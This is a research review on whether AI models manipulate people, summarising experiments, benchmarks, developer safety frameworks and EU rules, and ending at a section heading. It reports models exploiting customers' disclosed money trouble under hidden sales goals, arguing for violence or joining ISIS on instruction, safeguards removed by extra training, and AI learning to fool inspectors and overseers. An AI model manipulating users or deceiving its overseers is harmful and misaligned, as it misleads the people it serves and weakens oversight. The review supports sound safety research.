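Developers can test a model on thousands of people before releasing it and search every reply for signs of manipulation. These tests usually measure how often the model uses suspicious tactics, how many people change their minds, or whether it agrees to try to manipulate people. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another, and none of them shows whether a particular person changed their mind for good reasons. The rules on manipulation are vaguer than the tests and leave much of the judgement to companies.

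### Gemini with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and published the results in March 2026. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their view again. They then had chances to act on it. The nine experiments covered three subjects:

- In public policy, participants considered a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.
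- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a £1 bonus on their plan.
- In health, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, which kept participants from real harm. Participants may also have been easier to persuade because they had no experience with any of them.

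Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three conditions. The table lists the conditions, with the share of Gemini's replies on public policy that contained a manipulative cue.

| Condition | What participants met | Replies with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics | 30.3% |
| Hidden goal only | Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation | 8.8% |
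| Cards | No chatbot, only cards with arguments slanted towards one side | Not counted |

The researchers counted eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another AI model counted the manipulative cues. The researchers had checked its ratings against human ratings only for public policy, so they reported no counts for finance or health. The most common cues were appeals to fear, disparagement and appeals to guilt.

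These percentages are for single replies, and each conversation had at least five. If cues appeared at random, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time when Gemini was told to manipulate, and 37% when it had only a hidden goal. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, so the real shares may be lower. But many people in the hidden-goal group must have seen a cue too, which makes the contrast between the groups weaker than it looks.

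### More cues, but not many more converts

On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. The two versions did not clearly differ in their effects, although one used cues more than three times as often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity and efficacy need separate tests, because how often a model uses cues does not reliably predict how many people it will sway.

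The instructions to manipulate may still have had some effect. If the three subjects had equal numbers of participants, each condition had about 1,100 people per subject. Only those who began on the opposite side could switch. An experiment of that size could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

The instructions did help on the other subjects. In finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. In health, it was better at reversing them. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views about supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics made it dull, since participants found it more repetitive there. The cards in that experiment also looked like focus group reviews, which people may have found unusually convincing.

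The researchers also checked which cues were associated with people changing their minds. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side if their conversations included appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if the conversations included disparagement or cast doubt on their surroundings. Some of these links may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many without correcting for the number of tests. Causation could also run the other way, if Gemini appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. In health experiments that controlled who saw a frightening message, fear appeals usually worked.

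Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. India's results differed from those of Britain or the United States in 22 of the researchers' 24 comparisons, while British and American results were often similar. A developer that tests only on Americans could therefore badly misjudge how a model affects people elsewhere.

### Persuaded or manipulated?

The study's main weakness, which the earlier persuasion experiments share, is that its efficacy measure counts everyone who moved, whatever the cause. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy" instead of "manipulative efficacy".

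The comparison with cards doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation is usually more persuasive than a written message even when neither is manipulative. A better comparison would be a chatbot that announced its goal and argued for it honestly. If it changed as many minds as the chatbot instructed to manipulate, the manipulation would have had no added effect. The chatbot with only a hidden goal comes close to this comparison, but hiding the goal is manipulative under some of the philosophical accounts.

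Researchers could also test whether people's new views withstand scrutiny. After the second rating, they could show participants Gemini's instructions and the best case for the other side, then ask for a third rating. A change of mind that survived this would be much better evidence of rational persuasion. The experiment revealed the set-up to participants at the end but did not measure their views again.

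The list of cues also doesn't include making up facts or leaving them out, so a chatbot that calmly invented a statistic could get a perfect score. Leaving facts out was part of the design, since the researchers gave even the control group slanted cards.

### Will a model try?

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot would succeed in recruiting people for a terrorist group, so the research organisation FAR.AI measures whether a model would try. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes FAR.AI's test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE). Researchers instruct one model to persuade a second model, which plays the user, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 topics range from the merits of cake over pie to abducting people for ransom.

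In August 2025, many leading models followed instructions to argue for harmful acts. GPT-4o mini tried to convince a simulated user to attack strangers with a wrench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the plainly harmful topics, but almost never refused after extra training designed to remove its safeguards.

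Google responded quickly, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to argue for extreme positions. The improvement did not carry over to the next model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request to persuade on extreme topics, while newer GPT and Claude models almost never did. Akbulut and colleagues tested the same Gemini model, but their study could not have revealed the problem because it used only harmless subjects.

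APE evaluates what a model argues for, not how it argues. A polite, well-reasoned case for kidnapping counts as an attempt to persuade, and so does a threatening one. This makes sense for kidnapping, which nobody should argue for. It is less useful for a subject like AI risk, where making the case may be fine and people worry about the method.

### Manipulation depends on the job

Recent benchmarks suggest that models don't have one general tendency to manipulate that a single score could measure. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six kinds of task. In one, a model sells a product whose defects it knows, and a buyer asks it five factual questions. In another, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens according to how much each says it values them, so each can gain by exaggerating. In a third, a model argues for a false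 claim in front of three AI jurors.

In the first five tasks, a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another (the average correlation was 0.055). For example, the model ranked most manipulative in the debate was ranked least manipulative in sales.

Each of these correlations is very rough because it is based on only six models. The tasks also measured different things. The sales score was the share of answers that were false or misleading, which is a measure of propensity. The debate score depended on how much the jurors changed their views, which is closer to efficacy. We wouldn't expect the most honest seller to be the worst debater, so some of the disagreement between the scores probably comes from how the tasks were scored.

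Zaman and colleagues also varied the models' instructions, the rewards for manipulating, and the difficulty of the task, meaning how much a model needed to manipulate to succeed. Instructions and rewards mattered most when manipulating meant misrepresenting what the model was going to do, while difficulty mattered most when it meant distorting facts. This pattern could be due to chance in the first five tasks, but the researchers predicted the result of the sixth in advance and were right for all six models.

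An AI risk chatbot makes factual claims, and some are harder to defend honestly than others, so testers should have it argue for a range of them. A chatbot that argues honestly that developers sometimes lose control of AI agents might still mislead people when arguing that extinction is almost certain.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 everyday scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the user. Each model had an objective hidden from the user. A judge scored 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a possible total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 all averaged above 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it is about as capable, so a capable model need not be manipulative. Models tended to flatter users and encourage dependence when giving emotional support, and more often made things up or claimed false authority when discussing civic questions, purchases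 or life plans.

In CogManip, the simulated user gave in most when emotional blackmail was strongest, whereas real people were swayed less when Gemini appealed to their guilt. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o both played the simulated user and judged whether the user's behaviour looked manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues give another reason for caution about simulated users: Gemini used more manipulative cues when they replaced their participants with simulated ones.

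### Nine tests, seven winners

Persuasion tests can rank the same models differently. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasion on 15 models. One test asked the model to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat, and another asked it to play a con artist seeking donations. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation among the eight tests that gave consistent results was only 0.25.

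Refusals partly explain why the tests disagree. Suppose one model succeeds in 80% of its attempts but refuses half the tasks, while another succeeds in 50% and never refuses. If a refusal counts as a failure, the first model scores 40% and the second 50%, so the better persuader looks worse. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Without refusals, the average correlation between tests would still be only about 0.33.

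The kind of task also seemed to matter. Tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, and on most of them, models with greater general capability scored higher. Tests of manipulation did not agree with those tests or with one another. Eight tests are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it fits the results from Zaman and colleagues. A low score on one manipulation test shows little about how a model would do on another, and a company that could choose its test might be able to pick one that gives the result it wants.

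### What have the companies promised?

Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule. In September 2025, it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). This is a threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe, large-scale harm could reasonably result.

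A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger protection against theft. The company must also make a documented case that its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model publicly. The framework does not quantify "substantial" change, and it calls the threshold exploratory. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the whole framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

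OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers in the first version of its framework but dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify for tracking, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, and new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

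This argument has some merit, because a manipulated electorate is harmed slowly and can vote differently next time, whereas the harm from an engineered virus can't be undone. Google DeepMind makes a similar point in its framework, that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself, but uses it only to argue against very expensive security. If OpenAI's difficulty was that nobody could yet measure the risk well, it could have listed persuasion among the new framework's "research categories", which are for dangers that need more study before the company can track them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was not even on that list.

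Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy European and Californian rules, which lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The document describes three levels of capability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for propaganda campaigns, because a message may look harmless until a thousand accounts post it, but less convincing for a trusted assistant that gradually slants one minister's briefings.

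Anthropic's documents divide in the same way. According to a summary that Anthropic updated in July 2026, the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic assesses that risk under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which exists to meet legal requirements. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, it did not include manipulation in its list of risks.

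### What do the European rules add?

OpenAI and Anthropic both include manipulation in the documents they wrote for regulators, but not in the thresholds they set for themselves. A likely reason is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but Dementaviciute and colleagues note that it names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which developers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

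According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must also base decisions about developing and releasing a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and make particular people responsible for those risks. Another measure, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), requires them to keep the risks acceptable for as long as the model exists. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI uses its governance framework as its public summary under the code.

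The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, in Article 5, is narrower. Akbulut and colleagues give subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as examples of what it covers. The ban applies only where there is significant harm, which is hard to test for before release because an ethical experiment can't inflict it on participants. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes for this reason, and they point out that minor harm to many people could add up to serious harm to a society.

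### Two chatbots on AI risk

Suppose a campaign group builds two chatbots to win legislators' support for an AI safety law. The frank one says who runs it and what they want. It gives the full range of expert estimates and passes on the most alarming warnings along with the reasons to doubt them. The smooth one calls itself a neutral guide. It keeps a calm tone and never mentions an expert who puts the risk of extinction below 10%. The table shows how each might fare.

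| Test or rule | Frank chatbot | Smooth chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's cue count | Might do badly, if its warnings count as appeals to fear | Would probably do well |
| Google DeepMind's efficacy measure | Scores higher the more people it convinces | Scores higher the more people it convinces |
| APE | Counts as attempting persuasion | Counts only if the judge sees through the neutral tone |
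| CogManip | Would probably score low | Could score high, if the judge notices the omissions |
| OpenAI's limits on lobbying | Might break them | Might break them |
| Article 5 | Unlikely to apply | Applies only if significant harm is likely |

The cue count could easily rate the frank chatbot as more manipulative than the slanted one, because the judge would have to decide whether the frank chatbot's warnings were justified. If the group used the count to improve its chatbots, it might remove the warnings and keep the slant.

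OpenAI's limits on lobbying treat persuasion and manipulation alike because they concern what a group uses the model for. Even an honest chatbot might be prohibited if it is used to press legislators to pass a law. A chatbot that answered the same legislators' questions without asking for their votes would more likely be allowed.

The company frameworks and the EU code mostly bind the developer of the underlying model, not the campaign group that pays to use it. But if Google DeepMind learned that the group's chatbot, running on Gemini, was changing many legislators' minds, it would still have to work out whether this was manipulation on a dangerous scale or just a good argument reaching the right people, and its own efficacy measure could not distinguish the two.

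Testers could catch the smooth chatbot by giving the judge the full survey results and asking what each reply left out. But someone would first have to decide which facts a legislator needs, and people who disagree about the danger of AI are likely to disagree about that too.

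## Is a model that can persuade thereby able to manipulate?

It is tempting to think that rational persuasion and manipulation take the same skill, so that any model able to win over a legislator with good arguments could also win her over with bad ones. Whether that is true depends on what "able to manipulate" means. It could mean any of these:

- The model could manipulate people if someone instructed it to (capability).
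- It would manipulate people better than other people do.
- It tends to manipulate people when nobody has asked it to (propensity).

The case for "yes" usually runs like this:

1. To persuade someone, a model needs to know what they believe and how they will react to what it says.
2. To manipulate someone, it needs the same knowledge.
3. Only the goal differs, and whoever writes the model's instructions can change the goal.

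So a model that can persuade can also manipulate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) states the first two premises strongly, arguing that a model that understood someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses would know which arguments they find most convincing and which appeals would overcome their resistance. Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a model could manipulate people, not that it would do so unasked.

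### Persuading people without understanding them

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first premise in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people in terms of what they believe and want. In the researchers' game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. In one version, about AI policy, each proposal may affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, three for each proposal, but the listener knows only five.

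Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A. The listener starts out preferring C and would choose B if they had all the facts. They will choose A only if they hear two particular facts and don't hear two others. The persuader would fail by saying nothing or by telling the listener everything, so they must reveal only some of the facts. To choose the right ones, they have to know what the listener wants and already knows.

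In the first experiment, the listener was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing, and always chose the best proposal based on the facts it had. In the second, people played the listener, using values the researchers gave them. In the third, people used their own values. Some persuaders could see what the listener knew and wanted, while others had to find out. The table shows the win rates of human persuaders and of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

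| Listener | Persuader | Listener's mind hidden | Listener's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

A persuader who revealed facts at random would beat the program at most 7.5% of the time. That maximum comes from making six picks, with repeats allowed. The persuader then has a 22% chance, or (7/9)⁶, of missing both facts that spoil the plan, and in those cases a 34% chance of revealing both useful facts. So o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the program knew and wanted. It asked fewer questions than humans did (4.7 a game, compared with 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts.

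In the second experiment, o3 won about half its games against people without being told what they knew or valued, although it asked them almost nothing. Moore and colleagues calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of the time if the program had been the listener in the same conversations. Something other than a precise choice of facts must have persuaded people. They often said what they wanted to know without being asked, and they may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice in a tie. In one conversation, o3 also seems to have tried to change what the listener valued, by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

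These results have weaknesses. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games with human listeners, mostly because the listener hadn't started with the expected choice, and the 94% comes from 18 games. When minds were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders may have been due to chance. The program's unhelpfulness may also have put o3 at a disadvantage for reasons mostly unrelated to understanding minds. Newer models may be better at asking questions.

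Still, the first premise looks false as stated. A model can persuade people without working out what each of them believes, which fits the earlier evidence that persuasion improves a lot when a model supplies many facts but only a little when it has personal data. A chatbot could therefore be good at explaining AI risk and bad at finding a particular minister's weaknesses. The results in the right-hand column are less reassuring, because once o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it was about three times as good as people at choosing which facts to hold back, and people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

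### How much insight does manipulation need?

Some manipulation takes hardly any insight into the target, although the second premise treats manipulation as one skill. "Offer ends tonight" works on some shoppers whatever their psychology, and a made-up story about a laboratory accident might alarm almost any legislator. Iago, by contrast, had to know Othello well to choose jealousy as the emotion to exploit.

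Deceiving someone can also take more planning than informing them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and Cheke (2026) had models give characters particular beliefs by moving objects or sending characters into rooms, rather than by arguing with them. All the models, like humans, were better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which can take more steps to create. You can make Anna believe correctly that the keys are in the drawer by putting them there while she watches, but to make that belief false, you also have to get her out of the room and move the keys before she comes back. Slater and colleagues see this result as a good sign for AI safety, but it may not carry over to conversation, where telling a lie takes no more steps than telling the truth.

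Exploiting a weakness ought to need the most insight, but perhaps it doesn't if people announce their weaknesses. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants. Each customer's message included one sentence about their situation, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now." When assistants used such a sentence to push a product, they mostly relied on stock tactics:

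- They told anxious customers that the product would bring relief.
- They told customers who were short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment.
- They flattered customers who didn't understand the subject, or appealed to authority and to what other people do.
- They offered to be someone to rely on for customers who had nobody to ask.

For each weakness, open and commercial models favoured the same tactic. This looks much more like following a formula than like Iago's patient study of his victim. But the researchers measured what the assistants wrote, not its effect on real customers, so the formulas might work badly. Manipulating a wary person may still require the insight that o3 lacked.

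### One hidden sentence

Jiang and colleagues also provide the best test of the third premise. They first gave each model up to 540 everyday decisions between two options, asked it to make each decision 20 times, and kept those on which it had a clear preference. They then added a sentence to the model's instructions, which the customer couldn't see, to tell it that its objective was to get the customer to choose the other option.

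In one case, an airline passenger who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden sentence, but with it the model recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed it rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. To test whether models targeted customers' weaknesses, the researchers compared customers who disclosed one with customers who said the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." For example, if the hidden sentence raised the share of replies that use the customer's finances as leverage from 2% to 20% for poor customers and from 1% to 9% for comfortable ones, the targeting effect would be 18 minus 8, or 10 points. The actual effect in the open models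 was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these two weaknesses.

Most of the models resorted to exploitation when given only a goal, though nobody had told them to exploit anyone. An earlier experiment on people, by Sabour and colleagues, found a similar result. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective made the odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high, and people still rated them as helpful. Shen and colleagues report that the hidden objective alone worked nearly as well as explicit psychological strategies.

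A reply may become manipulative without any change in its wording. Jiang and colleagues took replies that pushed an option and replaced what the customer had disclosed with its opposite. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether AI judges rated the reply as exploiting the customer. "This plan spreads the cost" puts pressure on someone who has just said they can't pay, but only informs someone who can. So a developer can't make a model unable to manipulate by deleting a list of phrases.

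Two models did not fit the third premise. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3% of replies but used poor customers' money trouble against them less than the comparison would predict. When told to sell seat selection, it advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. So training matters as well as the prompt, because it can make a model resist a goal or pursue it less ruthlessly. These results don't show that the models are unable to manipulate people. FAR.AI removed GPT-4o's refusals with extra training, and might be able to do the same with these models.

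The experiment is a limited guide to arguments about AI risk because every hidden goal went against the model's own advice, which left the model few honest arguments. A chatbot told to say that AI poses a serious danger would mostly be repeating what it would say anyway. But language models put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at about 10% on average, so a chatbot told to argue that extinction is nearly certain would be arguing against its own judgment, as the airline's assistant was.

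### Could it, would it be better, and does it?

Today's leading models could manipulate people if someone told them to and their safeguards allowed it. We know this mainly because researchers have told models to mislead people, and the models have succeeded. The argument from shared skills adds little support because its first two premises are doubtful.

Whether models would be better manipulators than people depends on the kind of manipulation. Claude was better than paid humans at talking people into wrong quiz answers, and o3 was better at choosing which facts to withhold when it was given the listener's state of mind. Humans were better when they had to discover what a guarded listener, played by a program, wanted. A stranger's chatbot may know as little about a minister as o3 knew about that listener. An assistant that has handled her correspondence for a year knows far more, but nobody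 has tested such an assistant against a human adviser.

Being persuasive doesn't make a model manipulate unasked, as the difference between GPT-6.1-sol and most of the other models shows. But a model may still manipulate people when it is given a goal that involves persuading them. The airline asked its assistant only to sell vouchers, and the assistant also exploited poor passengers. A campaign that tells a chatbot to win support for a law is making the same kind of request. The chatbot may manipulate people even though the campaign never asked it to, and the campaign won't find out unless it reads the conversations.

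### An AI that doesn't understand people

If knowledge of people is part of what makes AI dangerous, developers could try to build AI that has very little of it. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a task-directed AGI (a "genie") whose designers stop it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. Such an AI might know almost everything about materials and machines despite knowing almost nothing about people.

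Yudkowsky thinks this could avoid several problems. The AI would be poorly equipped to manipulate its programmers. It wouldn't simulate people in such detail that the simulations might suffer, which he calls "mindcrime". It might also find it harder to improve its own design. It could still be capable of some pivotal acts, since designing tiny machines takes physics rather than psychology.

Such an AI would be difficult to build. It would need to reliably recognise when it was modelling humans, including when it modelled something they partly affect, such as traffic or the price of wheat. If people had to approve each new subject, an AI that raised one every second would soon overwhelm them. Arbital calls the restriction "very severe" even for an AI that only carries out limited tasks.

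An AI that can't tell what people mean would be especially poorly suited to communicating AI risk. Suppose a legislator asks why a company couldn't just unplug a dangerous system. She may be asking about technical obstacles, legal obstacles, or whether any manager would dare to do it. An AI that couldn't tell which she meant would probably say something correct that didn't answer her question. It might find the flaw in a laboratory's containment system, but humans would have to explain it.

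The results with o3 don't show that a model can persuade without being able to manipulate. Although o3 persuaded people without working out what each of them thought, it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains plenty of information about what people find convincing. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an AI that learned in artificial virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learned, as every chatbot does, from human text or video.

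### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on AI without human models, partly because such AI would be easier to check. In their example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has learned to please inspectors.

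An AI's knowledge of people could make passing an inspection weaker evidence that a design is good. Suppose half of all designs are good, and good designs always pass. If 10% of bad designs also pass, 91% of the designs that pass are good. If the AI's knowledge of people lets it get 60% of bad designs past the inspectors, that share falls to 63%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks improve, they become a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

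The same applies to a briefing on AI risk. If the system that wrote it knows what legislators find clear and balanced, a legislator's impression that the briefing is clear and balanced is weaker evidence that it is. The problem is worse here because a city eventually finds out whether its trains run, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past cases.

Kumar and Garrabrant also describe modelling people as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small mistake in building a system could turn modelling into manipulation. They don't think their arguments are decisive, because even a puzzle reveals something about the people who set it, and it is hard to describe a useful task to a machine that has no model of what people want.

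Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised two objections in a comment on Yudkowsky's entry. First, the restriction would make AI so much less useful that he would be shocked if people accepted it for the sake of safety. That would take extraordinary coordination and the failure of every other reasonable approach. Second, he argued that the restriction solves too little. If developers had an AI more or less under control, but it became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something would be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in another way.

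The first objection has held up, since the most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models trained on human writing. The second is persuasive about an AI that wants to harm people, because its wish to do harm is a bigger problem than its knowledge of people. It is less persuasive about the airline's assistant, which showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone but had a goal and a customer who had mentioned a weakness. Knowing less about people might have made the assistant harmless, but also much less useful to passengers.

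### Telling an explanation from a trick

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) transcribes a later conversation in which Garrabrant explains what he had come to mean by "close". He still thought a system might slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but he was now more concerned that someone looking inside the system couldn't tell which it was doing. He suggested that after 20 years of hard work, researchers might be able to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI trying to manipulate its overseer from one that was helping legitimately.

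Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was more optimistic about oversight. He also pointed out that avoiding human models has a safety drawback. It would rule out a promising kind of supervision, in which people give feedback on how an AI reasons and not just on its results, because the AI would probably learn about people from that feedback. He thought that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. By that standard, AI risk communication belongs with marketing, even if its purpose is good.

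Jiang and colleagues' results bear on this disagreement, although they studied only conversations, not the models' internals. They trained software to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the best version was right 83% of the time when given the customer's message as well as the reply. It worked about as well when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal. But when the goal was hidden, the software could hardly distinguish a push the company had instructed from the model's own advice. Two human readers were right only 56% and 66% of the time on a small sample, where guessing would give 50%. Garrabrant's pessimism therefore seems too strong for crude exploitation, which can usually be detected from the text, but more reasonable for hidden purposes.

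### An AI that ignores the effects of its words

A less drastic idea lets the AI understand people but stops it from considering how they will react to what it says. When asked a question, it searches what it knows for a fixed number of steps and gives its best answer. Supporters say such a system could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting the effects of one's words, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to build it.

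The claim is right about manipulation that depends on predicting how someone will react. An AI that doesn't predict a legislator's reactions can't decide to send its briefing late at night because she will be tired. But if developers keep whichever version of the system changes the most minds, they can select for manipulative output even though the system makes no such predictions. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a milder version of this problem, in which people keep fixing a system until its output passes their checks, and so drift towards output that fools them. They think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, but it doesn't disappear.

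A system that ignored the effects of its words would also be a poor teacher. It could say that researchers see a 10% chance of "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" without foreseeing that many readers will remember only the word "extinction". A good teacher anticipates such misunderstandings and prevents them.

### Arguments that favour the truth

A developer could limit how a model argues instead of what it knows or predicts. The usual reason to do this comes from Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), which distinguishes symmetric from asymmetric weapons. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines an asymmetric weapon as one that is inherently more powerful for one side than the other. Alexander's example is logical debate, which under ideal conditions favours whoever is right, because they can find better evidence.

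Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric weapons because they work for anyone. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company funded. If the film-makers are equally skilled, viewers will find both films convincing. Alexander doesn't object to using symmetric weapons, but he thinks that people who rely on them can win only "by coincidence".

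He sets strict conditions for a debate that could favour the truth. Two people must choose to talk to each other, without an audience keeping score. They must agree on the subject and stick to it, and each must accept that the other might be right. A chatbot that answers doubts about AI risk can meet most of these conditions, since its visitors chose to open the page and have more privacy than most people who argue online. But it fails the last condition if its instructions fix the conclusion in advance. The chatbot that insisted on six loaded chambers when a user would grant only five, for example, wasn't open to correction.

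Alexander illustrates that condition with a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She suggests that they both take the medicine, and he agrees. The medicine works, but half the time the patient it cures turns out to be her. A campaign that wants the advantage of a method that favours truth must likewise risk finding out that it was wrong and that AI is less dangerous than it thought.

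The quiz with Claude is a rough test of whether models' arguments favour the truth in practice, and the truth probably had some advantage. Honest help raised people's scores by about 12 points and misleading help lowered them by about 15, but scores had more room to fall than to rise. Claude achieved about two fifths of the possible improvement and only about a fifth of the possible damage. The advantage probably came partly from people already knowing many of the answers, so it might disappear on a question such as the chance of extinction, where they know much less.

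### Does a small edit turn it into the other kind?

Samin kept the chatbot's instructions private for fear that someone would edit them, and the argument over those instructions drew on Alexander's distinction. A critic thought Samin should probably not have made the chatbot if it might serve truth and nonsense equally well. A commenter replied that almost any useful tool would fail this test, and took Alexander to be writing about techniques of argument, not tools.

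These positions are compatible. A sound argument favours the truth no matter who built the machine that produced it, so a visitor has no reason to distrust one just because someone could have edited the machine's instructions. But the visitor can't see the instructions, and so can't tell whether anyone has edited them. For society as a whole, the machine matters more than any one argument, and a persuasive model that will argue either side is a symmetric weapon. One reader of Samin's announcement doubted that people worried about AI could win a contest between debating chatbots, because their opponents have billions of dollars to spend.

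Another reader suggested testing whether models are better at persuading people that AI is a serious risk or that it isn't. Testers could check whether a chatbot's method favours the truth by making it argue for the opposite conclusion under the same rules about evidence, and measuring how much less persuasive it became. They would have to start with questions whose answers they know, because a tie on AI risk could mean either that the method works equally well for both sides or that the evidence is evenly balanced. If the chatbot were just as persuasive when arguing for the wrong answers to those questions, its success in changing minds about AI would be no evidence that it was right.

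## Can a model be held to evidence-based argument?

Conspiracy theories are a good test of whether a chatbot's way of arguing favours the truth, because most are false but many people believe them. In recent experiments, models that were free to lie promoted these theories about as well as they refuted them. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive in promoting them, but it could still mislead people with true statements.

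### Talking people out of a theory

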